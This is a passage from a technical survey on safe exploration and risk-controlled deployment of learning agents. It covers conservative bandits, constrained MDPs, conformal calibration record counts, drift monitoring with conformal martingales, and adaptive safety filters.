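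Learned forecasts of cost are also unreliable when costly events are rare or measurements are noisy. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) notes that designers often compensate by raising all cost estimates, which can make the agent so cautious that it stops improving. The paper's method raises estimates mainly where they are both uncertain and high. Compared with an ordinary learned forecast, it reduced the average cost in a driving simulation from 5.65 to 5.05, still slightly above the limit of 5, and raised the reward from 7.54 to 8.84. A handover test that used such a forecast would sometimes let the new policy continue for too long.

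**The handover may come too late.** Suppose the car in the earlier example hands over when it is 41 metres from the wall, one metre more than it needs to stop. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the car travels another 10 metres before it starts to slow and hits the wall at about 34 kilometres per hour. A human driver who needs two seconds to react would have one metre left in which to brake. The forecast must therefore include the time the handover takes, and a slow fallback needs a much earlier warning.

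**The reference policy may be unsafe in states it has never visited.** Its safety record comes from situations that its own actions led to. For example, a cautious driver may have an excellent record because he never drives fast on wet roads. If he takes over from a faster driver in the middle of a wet bend, his habit of braking firmly may cause a skid.

SOOPER's test accounts for this by forecasting the reference policy's cost from the state the new policy has reached and adding a penalty if that state is unfamiliar. The protection depends on how well uncertainty is measured. Several neural networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong prediction, and the penalty is then too small in the states where it is most needed.

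The same problem affects single decisions. The medical reference model in the earlier example has an overall risk of 2.5%, but a 10% risk on the rare-disease questions it would receive. Joshi and colleagues' calibration includes this higher risk because it measures the results of the combined policy. For episodes, developers can run the new policy in a simulator, collect the states in which it triggers a handover, and measure how often the reference policy fails from those states. If 5% of episodes end in a handover and the reference policy fails in a fifth of those, handovers alone add one percentage point to the failure rate, regardless of how rarely the reference policy fails when used on its own.

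## When exploration can start at once and when caution must come first

A safe reference policy protects an agent while it tries new behaviour, but many older methods require that policy to act alone for a while first. This period can last nine decisions when the agent has to build up a reserve of earnings, or half a million episodes when it has to learn what its actions cost.

### Building up a reserve

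*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. The paper treats this as a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees only that action's reward. The default action earns $\mu_0$ per round on average. After every round $t$, the expected rewards of the actions chosen so far must add up to at least $(1-\kappa)\mu_0 t$, where $\kappa$ is the share of the default's earnings that the agent may give up.

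Suppose the agent plays the default $n$ times and then tries a new action that may earn nothing. It stays within the rule only if

$$n\mu_0\ \ge\ (1-\kappa)(n+1)\mu_0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n\ \ge\ \frac1\kappa-1 .$$

For $\kappa=0.1$, the agent has to play the default nine times before it first tries the new action. If the new action earns nothing, the reserve is empty again and the agent needs nine more default rounds before the next trial. A company that shows a new page to every tenth visitor uses the same ratio.

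The agent can explore faster only when it has evidence that a new action earns some reward. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, credits each new action with the lowest average reward consistent with its results so far. Suppose there are four new actions, each action's rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and the bounds must hold with 95% confidence. Under the simpler of the paper's two formulas for the bounds, an action whose true average reward is 0.6 typically gets no credit until the agent has tried it about 100 times. If the default earns 0.5 on average, the new action stops reducing the reserve once its credit reaches 0.45, which takes about 2,500 trials.

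The simplest way to satisfy the rule is to build the whole reserve at the start and then explore freely. This multiplies the worst-case regret of a standard bandit algorithm by about $1/(\kappa\mu_0)$, or 20 in the example. Conservative UCB alternates between the default and the new actions instead. With $K$ new actions, its regret over $n$ rounds is at most of the order

$$\sqrt{nKL}+\frac{KL}{\kappa\mu_0},$$

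where $L$ grows like the logarithm of $n$. The first term is the regret of the standard algorithm, so the constraint adds a cost instead of multiplying the regret. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid an added cost of order $K/(\kappa\mu_0)$ in the worst case, even if the company checks its revenue only once, at the end. In their simulations, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as the unconstrained algorithm.

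Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, extend the idea to decisions that depend on a context, such as which advertisement to show to which visitor. They assume that the expected reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights. In each round, the agent takes the most promising action if the revenue rule would hold even under the worst weights that fit the data, and otherwise follows the baseline. The number of baseline rounds has an upper bound that doesn't depend on how long the agent runs, but the bound is loose. With five features, $\kappa=0.1$, a baseline reward of 0.5 and plausible values for the other constants, it is millions of rounds.

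Kazerouni and colleagues also point out that a good estimate of the baseline's reward may be little help in estimating the rewards of other actions, because the data come only from the baseline's actions. A long run of baseline rounds makes room for experiments but doesn't show which ones are worth trying.

### Waiting until a cautious plan is feasible

In an episode, the agent also has to learn where its actions lead. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm, OptPess-LP, for an agent that knows a reference policy and its expected cost. With high probability, every policy the agent runs stays within the cost budget.

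Before each episode, the agent estimates the cost of each action in each state and adds a penalty that shrinks as it gains experience of that action. A policy qualifies if its total estimated cost, including penalties, is within the budget. At first the penalties are so large that even the reference policy, which the agent already knows is safe, may not qualify. The agent runs it anyway, which gradually reduces the penalties for the actions that policy usually takes. Once the reference policy's penalised cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the budget, policies close to it qualify too. The agent then chooses the qualifying policy with the highest estimated reward, including a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.

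Suppose the budget is 3 and the reference policy costs 0.6, so the slack is 2.4. The penalised cost has to fall below 1.8, which leaves about 1.2 for penalties. The penalties shrink as one over the square root of the number of visits, so halving the slack makes the wait roughly four times as long.

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, shorten this wait. Their agent also plans with the most favourable model of the environment that fits the data, which makes it easier to find a plan that qualifies. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the opening period lasts at most

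$$\frac{S^2AH^4}{\text{slack}^2}$$

episodes, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps per episode. The corresponding bound for OptPess-LP has $S^3$ instead of $S^2$, and when the slack is below 1 it too grows with the inverse square of the slack.

These numbers are large even for toy problems. One of Bura and colleagues' test environments has three states, two actions, six steps, a budget of 3 and a baseline with a cost of 0.6. The formula gives about 4,000 episodes, or 16,000 if the slack is half as large. For a video-streaming task with 21 buffer levels and ten steps, it gives about 550,000.

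Neither algorithm broke the constraint in either test. OptPess-LP stayed with the baseline for so long that its regret kept growing at a constant rate, while DOPE switched to better policies much sooner. Baselines that used more of the budget led to somewhat lower regret, although the formula predicts a longer wait for them, probably because they also earned more reward while in use.

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tightened the penalties further. Over $K$ episodes, their algorithm's regret is at most of the order

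$$\frac{H^{2.5}\,S\sqrt{AK}}{\text{slack}},$$

compared with $H^3S\sqrt{AK}/\text{slack}$ for DOPE. For episodes of 100 steps, the new bound is ten times lower. If the slack is proportional to the length of the episode, the bound depends on $H$ in the best possible way. But the agent still begins with a period in which only the baseline acts.

These algorithms need data from the reference policy, but that data could be collected before deployment. If an operator has already logged the states, actions and costs of enough episodes, the agent can compute its penalties from the logs and may have a qualifying plan on the first day.

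### Growing outward from a safe set

SafeOpt, an algorithm that Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, lets the agent explore from the first round, but only in small steps. The agent adjusts a setting, such as a dose, and must keep a measured safety score above a threshold. SafeOpt starts from a few settings known to be safe and assumes that the score changes by at most a known amount per unit of the setting.

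For example, a doctor may know that a dose of 10 mg has a safety score of at least 8, that the minimum acceptable score is 5, and that the score changes by at most 0.5 per milligram. Any dose from 10 mg to 16 mg is then safe, because the score can't fall by more than 3 over 6 mg. If a trial at 16 mg shows a score of at least 7, the safe range extends to 20 mg. SafeOpt picks the dose with the most uncertain score from those that could extend the safe range or turn out to be the best.

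This kind of exploration can't cross a range of unsafe doses. If doses between 25 and 30 mg are unsafe and the best dose is 35 mg, the agent never finds it. The size of the steps again depends on slack. A starting dose with a score of exactly 5 has none, so the agent couldn't certify any other dose as safe and couldn't move. If the score can change by 1 per milligram instead of the assumed 0.5, even the first step could be harmful.

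### Mixing in the new policy from the first episode

More recent work shows that an agent with some slack can try an untested policy in the first episode by choosing at random between it and the reference policy. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, use this method for tasks whose rewards can change arbitrarily between episodes. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to tasks with competing objectives, such as speed and energy use.

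The calculation assumes the worst about the new policy. Let $R_0$ be the risk of the reference policy, $B$ the maximum loss and $\alpha$ the tolerance. If the agent uses the new policy with probability $p$, its risk is at most $(1-p)R_0+pB$. This stays within the tolerance if

$$p\ \le\ \frac{\alpha-R_0}{B-R_0}.$$

The medical model from the earlier sections has a risk of 2%, with a tolerance of 5%. The new model may therefore answer $0.03/0.98=3.1\%$ of questions immediately, even if all its answers might be false. The same formula applies to episodes, using the expected costs and the budget of a whole episode.

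As data accumulate, the agent replaces $B$ with an upper bound on the new policy's cost. Once it knows the new medical model makes false claims in at most 10% of answers, it can use that model for $0.03/0.08=37.5\%$ of questions. When the bound falls to 5%, it can use the new model for all questions. Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs stays within the budget from the first episode on.

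The guarantee applies to the expected cost before the random choice of policy. In both papers, the untested policy in the first episode picks its actions uniformly at random, and in Li and colleagues' algorithm the agent follows the policy it has drawn until the episode ends. A car that drew this policy would drive at random for a whole trip, which most passengers would probably consider unsafe even though the average cost over all trips might be acceptable. A designer can start from a trained policy instead, since the calculation already assumes the worst possible cost.

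Even when it can start exploring at once, an agent with little slack still learns slowly. At a share of 3.1%, it runs the new policy in only about one of every 33 episodes. Stradi and colleagues prove that this kind of penalty is unavoidable for any algorithm that keeps total violations low enough. For each such algorithm, there are environments in which its regret over $T$ episodes is at least of the order $\sqrt T/\text{slack}$.

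The agent also has to know the reference policy's cost. If it doesn't, Li and colleagues have it run the reference policy until the measured slack clearly exceeds the statistical error. This brings back an opening period whose length grows with the inverse square of the slack. If the agent doesn't know any safe policy either, they guarantee only that total violations stay below a constant, however long the agent learns.

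### Using records that already exist

Conformal policy control avoids an opening period in another way. Prinster and colleagues describe safe exploration as possible "from the first moment of deployment". Their method needs past trials, but no new ones before the first action.

The smallest number of records follows from the calibration check, which adds one imaginary record with the maximum loss. If the $n$ real records contain no violations and all have the same weight, the check requires

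$$\frac{B}{n+1}\le\alpha,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n\ge\frac B\alpha-1 .$$

With a maximum loss of 1 and a tolerance of 10%, this is again nine.

Both calculations give nine because each allows for one worst-case outcome and limits it to a tenth of the total. But Wu and colleagues' $\kappa$ is the share of past earnings that the agent may give up, and any unused allowance accumulates, so after 900 default rounds the agent can take 100 worthless actions in a row. The tolerance $\alpha$ limits the expected loss of each policy that the agent deploys, so a long harmless period doesn't make a harmful one acceptable later. Earnings also don't measure harm, since a website can lose a tenth of its revenue without harming anyone, and a medical model can raise revenue while giving more false answers.

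Nine records are also only enough for the reference policy itself, because equal weights mean that nothing has changed yet. If the new policy takes some actions up to $W$ times as often as the reference policy, the imaginary record gets a weight of $W$, while the real ones still have an average weight of about 1. The minimum then rises to $W(B/\alpha-1)$. For a maximum loss of 1 and no recorded violations:

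| Tolerance | $W=1$ | $W=2$ | $W=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 18 | 45 |
| 5% | 19 | 38 | 95 |
| 1% | 99 | 198 | 495 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1,998 | 4,995 |
| one in a million | 999,999 | about 2 million | about 5 million |

Most records do contain violations. If the limited policy has a true risk of $R$, an average set of records passes the check when

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{W(B-\alpha)}{\alpha-R}.$$

Suppose the medical model's developers want a policy with a risk of 4%, which takes some actions up to 2.5 times as often as the current model. At a tolerance of 5%, they need about 240 records. This number grows with the inverse of the remaining slack, while DOPE's opening period grows with the inverse square. Conformal calibration needs less data partly because its guarantee holds only on average, whereas DOPE's bounds must hold with high probability in every episode. DOPE also has to learn how the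 environment responds.

The cautious period therefore already took place when somebody ran the reference policy, logged what it did and found out which actions caused harm. A hospital that installs the medical model for the first time has no such records, so the check fails at every limit and the agent keeps the reference policy. The hospital has to begin with a cautious period, although collecting 240 checked answers may take only a few days.

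A reserve of earnings is harder to build in advance. If the company in the bandit example counted last year's revenue towards its reserve, the agent could give up more than a month's revenue at once without breaking the rule, which exists to prevent such a loss. Evidence about harm doesn't have this drawback, because old records aren't used up when the agent relies on them.

### Rare catastrophes

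A tolerance of one in a million requires about a million labelled records with no violations. If a medical service answers 1,000 questions a day and experts check every answer, collecting these records takes 2.7 years. If the new policy may take some actions 7.5 times as often as the old one, collecting enough records takes about 20 years.

A good reference policy may also fail the check by bad luck. Suppose its true risk is one in two million, half the tolerance. In a million records, it has a 39% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. If it did, the operators would need about two million records. A high-probability guarantee would require more records from the start, because being 95% sure that a risk is below one in a million takes about three million records without a catastrophe.

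The theorem behind conformal policy control is also nearly useless at this scale, because its stability term would have to be about one in a million or less. A single catastrophe in a million records determines whether the agent may depart from the reference policy at all.

One reply is to measure a more common event that usually comes before the catastrophe. If one hard-braking event in 1,000 ends in a collision, keeping hard braking below 0.1% of trips keeps such collisions below one in a million trips. Checking this takes about 1,000 records instead of a million. The method works only if the link between the two events stays the same under the new policy. If the new policy follows other cars more closely, one hard-braking event in 100 might end in a collision. With hard braking at 0.1% of trips, the collision rate would then be ten times the tolerance. The method would also miss collisions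 in which the car never brakes.

Simulators can supply millions of episodes, and developers can concentrate the tests on dangerous conditions, as Jang and colleagues did for their industrial controllers. But the simulator has to be accurate to about one part in a million. If it leaves out a fault that causes a crash on one trip in 100,000, the tests will miss a risk ten times the tolerance. Simulators are therefore more useful for finding dangerous policies than for certifying safe ones.

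Knowledge of how a system works can rule out some catastrophes without any records. For example, if an insulin pump physically can't deliver a fatal dose, no policy can cause a fatal overdose with it. A shield or a braking-distance calculation gives similar protection when its model is right. These measures protect only against catastrophes that somebody has thought of.

The ratio cap helps with the others. With a cap of ten, a new policy meets the tolerance if the reference policy causes catastrophes in at most one case in ten million. To be 95% sure that it does, its operators need about 30 million cases without a catastrophe. That number is more attainable when catastrophes can be identified without an expert. A company with a large fleet of vehicles learns about every fatal crash without reviewing each trip. A wrong diagnosis that kills a patient a year later is much harder to trace.

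A user can calibrate one limit for common harms, set a second from the ratio bound for catastrophes, and apply the stricter of the two. This still assumes that the future resembles the past. Cohen and colleagues worried, in the case of learned imitators, that a disaster may depend on a situation that has never come up, which no number of old records would reveal.

### Conditions for an immediate start

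The reference policy's risk needs to be below the tolerance by some margin. Prinster and colleagues accept a policy whose risk equals the tolerance, but with 1,000 records and both values at 5%, such a policy passes the check slightly less than half the time. The medical model, with a risk of 2%, passes almost every time. If there is no margin, the operators can have the reference policy decline more questions or openly decide to accept a higher risk.

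The developers need enough labelled records that they haven't used for training. The formula above gives a rough estimate of how many, once they have guessed how risky the limited policy will be and how far it will depart from the old one. Labelling records usually takes more work than collecting them. An expert who checks ten answers an hour needs 24 hours for 240 answers and 100 hours for 1,000. If only some records are labelled, the choice of which ones to label must not depend on how bad they look.

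The two policies have to overlap unless the agent uses Li and colleagues' random mixing, which assumes the worst about everything the new policy does. If the new medical model answers in tables and the old one never did, mixing would let the new model answer 3.1% of questions with tables from the first day, and those answers would supply the missing records. But there would no longer be a limit on how much more common unmeasured harms could become.

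The contexts have to come from the same source as the calibration data. A model calibrated on summer questions may get a different mix in the flu season, which can change its risk even if its behaviour stays the same. An operator who expects such a change soon after launch should wait for records from the new conditions or start with a stricter limit.

Harm also has to be detected quickly. If false answers take six months to discover, the developers can calibrate on records at least six months old, but older records are less likely to reflect current conditions.

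Delayed feedback also matters after launch. A service that gives 1,000 answers a day and learns about errors after a month will have given 30,000 answers before the first results arrive. If the new policy's true risk is 10% instead of the intended 5%, about 1,500 more of those answers will be false than planned. The operators can cut this excess to about 150 by giving the new policy only a tenth of the questions in the first month.

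## Keeping the bound valid as policies and conditions change

After the first round of deployment, the agent has new records and usually trains a better policy on them. For example, if protein sequences with a certain pattern scored well in round one, the round-two policy proposes more of them. The records now come from several policies, and the agent chose each later policy based on earlier results. Researchers call this feedback covariate shift, in which past data change which actions the agent takes, while the consequences of any given action stay the same. Clara Fannjiang and colleagues analysed a single round of it in 2022, and *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to many rounds. The 2024 paper is about prediction intervals, but conformal policy control uses the same weights.

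### Weighing every possible order of the records

If records are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the newest. With feedback, some are more likely to be the newest than others. The exact weight of a record is the probability that it came last, given the whole set of records but not their order:

$$\tilde w_i=\frac{\sum_{\sigma:\,\sigma(t)=i} f(z_{\sigma(0)},\dots,z_{\sigma(t)})}{\sum_{\sigma} f(z_{\sigma(0)},\dots,z_{\sigma(t)})} .$$

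Here $z_0,\dots,z_t$ are the records, including the new one, $\sigma$ runs over all their possible orders, and $f$ is the probability of the records arriving in a given order. Part of $f$ describes how the world responds to each action, which the agent doesn't know, but that part is the same for every order and cancels. This leaves the probability of each action given the records before it, which the agent can compute.

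Suppose the reference policy takes action a 80% of the time and action b 20% of the time. The set contains one harmless a and one harmful b. After a harmless a, the agent's next policy takes b 50% of the time, and after a harmful b, it takes a 90% of the time. The order a, b has probability $0.8\times0.5=0.40$, and the order b, a has probability $0.2\times0.9=0.18$. The exact weight of b is therefore $0.40/0.58=69\%$. A calculation that treated the second policy as fixed in advance would give b a weight of 80% if a came first and 31% if b came first.

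The number of orders soon becomes unmanageable. Even though the order of the original records doesn't matter, with 100 of them and one new action per round, the exact weights involve about 12 billion terms after five rounds and $1.7\times10^{20}$ after ten. Prinster and colleagues therefore proposed counting only the last few rounds. Counting three reduces the ten-round calculation to 1.3 million terms.

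These shortened weights were tested on simulated protein design, starting with 32 training and 32 calibration records. When the weights covered three or four rounds, the prediction intervals contained the true value at least as often as intended in all ten design steps. With weights that covered one round, or with standard conformal prediction, they fell short in some steps. However, some of the successful intervals were infinitely wide and so gave the user no information. Limiting how strongly the agent could favour particular sequences kept the intervals finite, which is also what a ratio limit does.

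### Treating past policies as one mixture

Conformal policy control uses a faster approximation. It treats all past records as if they came from a single policy, $\pi_{\text{mix}}$, that mixes the past policies, and gives each record the weight

$$w_i(\beta)=\frac{\pi_t^{(\beta)}(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{mix}}(a_i\mid x_i)} .$$

The computing time then grows only in proportion to the number of records.

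Pooling also makes the records more useful. In the three-action example, suppose the agent has 1,000 records from the reference policy and 1,000 from the limited policy at $\beta=3$. The mixture takes action c 8.5% of the time, so the largest weight for the optimised policy falls from 20 to 4.7. The 2,000 records are about as informative as 760 direct observations of that policy, compared with 180 if they had all come from the reference policy.

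The approximation ignores how an action's results affect whether the agent tries it again. Suppose an action does harm half the time and the agent tries it twice. If both trials do harm, the agent never tries the action again. Otherwise, it tries the action twice more. The harm rate in the pooled records then averages 56%, because the agent never gathers the further evidence that would tend to offset two unlucky results. This error is on the cautious side. An agent that repeated the action only after two bad results would get an average of 44%, which makes the action look safer than it is.

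Prinster and colleagues prove their multi-round guarantee only for the exact weights. The theorem does not strictly apply when the mixture is used, so support for the method in later rounds comes from the experiments.

Even with exact weights, the guarantee covers only the average risk in each round. If the expected loss is 5% in every round, it is also 5% on average across the series. But each new calibration adds another chance of deploying a policy whose risk exceeds the tolerance. In the earlier example with 100 records and a tolerance of 10%, one user in four deployed a policy with a risk of 12.4%. Over ten independent calibrations, the chance of deploying such a policy at least once is 94%.

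### Replacing the reference policy

The published formula caps every later policy relative to the original $\pi_0$. As the agent improves, more of its preferred actions may be rare under $\pi_0$, and the cap keeps it from taking them often. A designer may therefore want to make the latest limited policy the new reference.

The small changes allowed at each update then compound, as they do with trust-region updates. If each policy may take an action up to 1.5 times as often as the one before, then after ten updates the policy may take it up to about 58 times as often as the original. A harm that nobody measures could rise from one answer in 10,000 to about one in 170.

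Calibration still limits the harms that are measured, but it tends to leave little margin below the tolerance. A policy calibrated to a 5% tolerance may have a risk close to 5%, so if it were used as the reference, it would fail the next check about half the time. The agent would then fall back on a policy that might exceed the tolerance.

It is safer to keep the original policy as the fallback and add a second cap relative to it, so that departures can't accumulate. Developers should also test a limited policy on fresh records before making it the reference. If the policy makes false claims in 4% of answers, a typical sample of 2,000 checked answers is enough to show with 95% confidence that its risk is below 5%.

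### Changes the agent did not cause

Likelihood ratios correct only for changes in the agent's own behaviour. Suppose a clinic for rare diseases starts using the medical model:

| Kind of question | Share before | Share after | Reference model's risk | New model's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 70% | 1% | 2% |
| Rare diseases | 10% | 30% | 11% | 20% |
| Overall risk before | | | 2.0% | 3.8% |
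| Overall risk after | | | 4.0% | 7.4% |

Neither model has changed, so every likelihood ratio is still correct, and a ratio cap of 2.5 still keeps the new model's risk within 2.5 times the reference model's. But the reference model's risk has doubled, so the cap now allows a risk of 10% instead of 5%, and the new model exceeds the 5% tolerance.

If the operators know the new mix of questions, they can correct for it by weighting each old record about a rare disease by 3 and each routine one by 0.78. Such weights are hard to estimate when there are hundreds of features instead of two categories. *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) proposes a way to adapt to an unknown shift without estimating the full likelihood ratio.

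*Robust Validation* (2020) tested standard conformal prediction intervals, which don't account for changing conditions, on nine datasets. It shifted the mix of inputs along the direction in which they already varied most. Even small shifts often made the intervals miss the true values, sometimes by a wide margin.

If a laboratory replaces its synthesiser, a sequence that the old machine could make may fail on the new one. The recorded losses are then out of date, and no reweighting can correct them.

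Adversarial users can look for contexts in which the model fails. Suppose someone finds a way of phrasing questions that always produces a false answer. If questions phrased this way grow to 5% of traffic, the new model's overall risk rises from 3.8% to 8.6%. Reweighting the old records can't correct for this because they contain no such questions. Recalibrating on recent records helps, but an attacker can then look for another phrasing.

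### Monitoring for change

Operators who can't predict a change can still try to detect it early. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) developed a monitor based on conformal martingales, which accumulate evidence the way a gambler accumulates winnings.

For each new case, the monitor computes a score for how unusual it is, such as the size of the model's prediction error. It then finds the share $p$ of all scores, old and new, that are at least as high, breaking ties at random. If nothing has changed, $p$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Imagine a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each case by

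$$1+e\,(p-0.5),$$

choosing $e$ from −1, 0 and 1 before seeing $p$. With $e=-1$, a value of $p=0.1$ multiplies the stake by 1.4, and $p=0.9$ multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, no strategy can increase the stake on average. If cases become more unusual, low values of $p$ become common and the stake grows. With $p=0.1$ every time, it would pass 100 after 14 cases.

The monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches a threshold $c$. If nothing has changed, the probability of an alarm is at most $1/c$, however long the monitor runs. A threshold of 100 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 1%.

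An ordinary conformal martingale also reacts to harmless changes. If a hospital starts to see more young patients, whose risk of sepsis is easier to predict, the data change but the predictions don't get worse. WATCH runs a second martingale that uses only the inputs. When the second martingale detects a change, the main monitor reweights the old cases to match the new mix, and it raises an alarm only if reweighting isn't enough. If both detect a change, the inputs have probably moved too far from the old data. If only the main monitor does, the link between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

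In tests where that link changed, WATCH raised the alarm after an average of 116 to 190 cases, depending on the dataset. A method that tracked the model's errors directly, with the same 1% limit on false alarms, took 537 to 803. The advantage was much smaller for monitors that may occasionally raise a false alarm and restart, with 102 to 156 cases against 111 to 193. At the medical model's new risk of 7.4%, a delay of 190 answers would mean about five more false answers than the tolerance allows. The main monitor needs the outcomes, so slow feedback adds to the delay, but the input monitor works without them and can give an earlier warning.

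The guarantee on false alarms requires that new data not depend on the order of earlier values, though they may depend on which values occurred. An agent whose training depends on the order of its data could violate this assumption. Early versions of the paper left the assumption out. Prinster and colleagues found a counterexample to the original theorem, corrected the theorem, and report that their experiments are unaffected. The tests also used models that make predictions, not agents that act on them.

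### Tightening after errors

An alarm doesn't specify how cautious the agent should become. Adaptive conformal methods adjust the level of caution after every step. The basic rule, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published in 2021, is

$$\rho_{t+1}=\rho_t+\eta\,(\rho-\text{err}_t).$$

The user chooses the target error rate $\rho$ and the step size $\eta$. The variable $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. A lower working level $\rho_t$ means more caution. With $\rho=0.2$ and $\eta=0.05$, an error lowers the working level by 0.04 and a success raises it by 0.01, so the changes cancel out when one step in five is an error.

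Over $T$ steps, the error rate differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max(\rho_1,\,1-\rho_1)+\eta}{T\eta}.$$

This holds for any sequence of data, even one chosen by an adversary. If the working level starts at 0.2, the bound is $17/T$. The error rate may then be as high as 37% over the first 100 steps and 21.7% over the first 1,000, and for the first 21 steps the bound allows an error at every step. The method becomes more conservative only after it makes errors, so it is unsuitable where one error can be fatal.

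*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses this rule to decide when to hand control to a safe policy. Its filter, ACoFi, uses a learned forecast of how safe the system will be after a proposed action. An ordinary filter hands over control when the forecast falls below a fixed threshold. ACoFi also compares each forecast with an updated estimate after the next observation and records how much the forecast overestimated safety. With a working level of 0.2, it subtracts the 80th percentile of these overestimates from the next forecast before deciding whether to hand over control. If the forecast overestimated safety by more than this margin, ACoFi counts an error and uses a higher percentile next time.

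At the first step the list is empty and the margin is zero, so Huriot and colleagues advise choosing a first action that is already safe. The filter then hands over control for a few steps until it has enough comparisons to set a margin.

In the main test, a simulated car had to reach goals while avoiding obstacles, using only camera images. These are averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps:

| Policy | Steps judged unsafe | Steps under the safe policy | Goals reached |
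|---|---|---|---|
| New policy alone | 287 | 0 | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.2 |
| ACoFi, target 50% | 54 | 438 | 1.0 |
| ACoFi, target 20% | 36 | 424 | 1.2 |
| ACoFi, target 10% | 20 | 463 | 0.8 |

At a target of 20%, ACoFi had about a quarter as many unsafe steps as the fixed threshold and reached as many goals. But both filters reached about 80% fewer goals than the new policy did without a filter. In a simpler driving task with random changes to speed and steering, ACoFi reduced unsafe steps from 3.4 to 2.4 per run, and every car reached all its goals.

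The learned safety estimate determines which steps count as unsafe, so these numbers don't measure collisions. The guarantee depends on the same estimate and doesn't certify that the safe policy is safe. It also limits errors as a share of all steps, so if the safe policy handles half the steps without error, a 20% target allows errors in 40% of the new policy's steps. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft safety guarantee.

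Adaptive methods are most useful for changes nobody can describe in advance. When the agent causes the change, it can compute the effect on its actions and adjust before any errors occur. In Prinster and colleagues' 2024 active-learning tests, weights that accounted for three rounds kept interval coverage at its target over 70 steps, while the adaptive method fell below it.

### Agents whose tools and sources change

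A language-model agent that looks up documents and calls other programs can go wrong before it writes its answer. The documents and programs may also change after calibration. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) calibrates the whole run instead of only the final answer. Suppose that in 100 accepted runs, 4 answers are visibly wrong and another 6 look right but rest on an irrelevant document or a faulty program output. Checking only the answers would give a failure rate of 4%, but the rate for whole runs is 10%.

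The method gives each step a risk score $S_j$ between 0 and 1 and combines the scores into

$$S=1-\prod_j(1-S_j).$$

Scores of 0.1 for the document search, 0.2 for a tool call and 0.05 for the answer give a combined score of 0.32. The system accepts runs whose combined score is below a threshold. For other runs, it can search again, use a safer tool, decline to answer or ask a person. A run has a loss of 1 if the system accepts it and any of its steps failed. Accepting fewer runs cannot raise this loss, so the original conformal rule applies without a stability term. The steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, but whole runs must be exchangeable.

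When conditions drift, the method gives more weight to old runs that resemble current ones. Opoku and Banahene prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the risk exceeds the tolerance by at most $L\,W$. Here $W$ is the distance that remains between old and current runs after this weighting, and $L$ is the most that the failure rate can change per unit of distance. The user has to estimate $L$ and $W$, and the features used to measure distance must capture whatever causes the new failures.

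The most realistic test used an agent that searched public Wikipedia passages and sometimes called a counting tool. It did not use a commercial language model. Halfway through, the tasks became much harder: the document search then failed in 91% of them. The target was 8%:

| Method | Risk after the change |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 35.5% |
| Document search only | 14.5% |
| Whole run, no adjustment for drift | 22.9% |
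| ToolChain-CRC | 5.5% |

ToolChain-CRC met the target but accepted only 13.6% of the runs. The paper defines risk as the share of all runs that the system accepts but that fail. If the table uses that definition, about 40% of the accepted runs failed. A user who wants most accepted answers to be sound has to limit the failure rate among those answers directly.

The drift theorem doesn't explain this result either. It requires the estimated risk to be below the tolerance by

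$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{2n_{\text{eff}}}},$$

where $m$ is the number of thresholds tried. The old runs were worth about 321 current ones. With 100 thresholds and 95% confidence, the required margin is 11 percentage points, more than the whole 8% tolerance. In another test, the estimated allowance for drift was 67.5 percentage points, while the measured risk was 0.3% because the system intervened in 98% of runs. Opoku and Banahene present this allowance as a warning that the old runs no longer represent current conditions, and recommend collecting new calibration runs when it is large.
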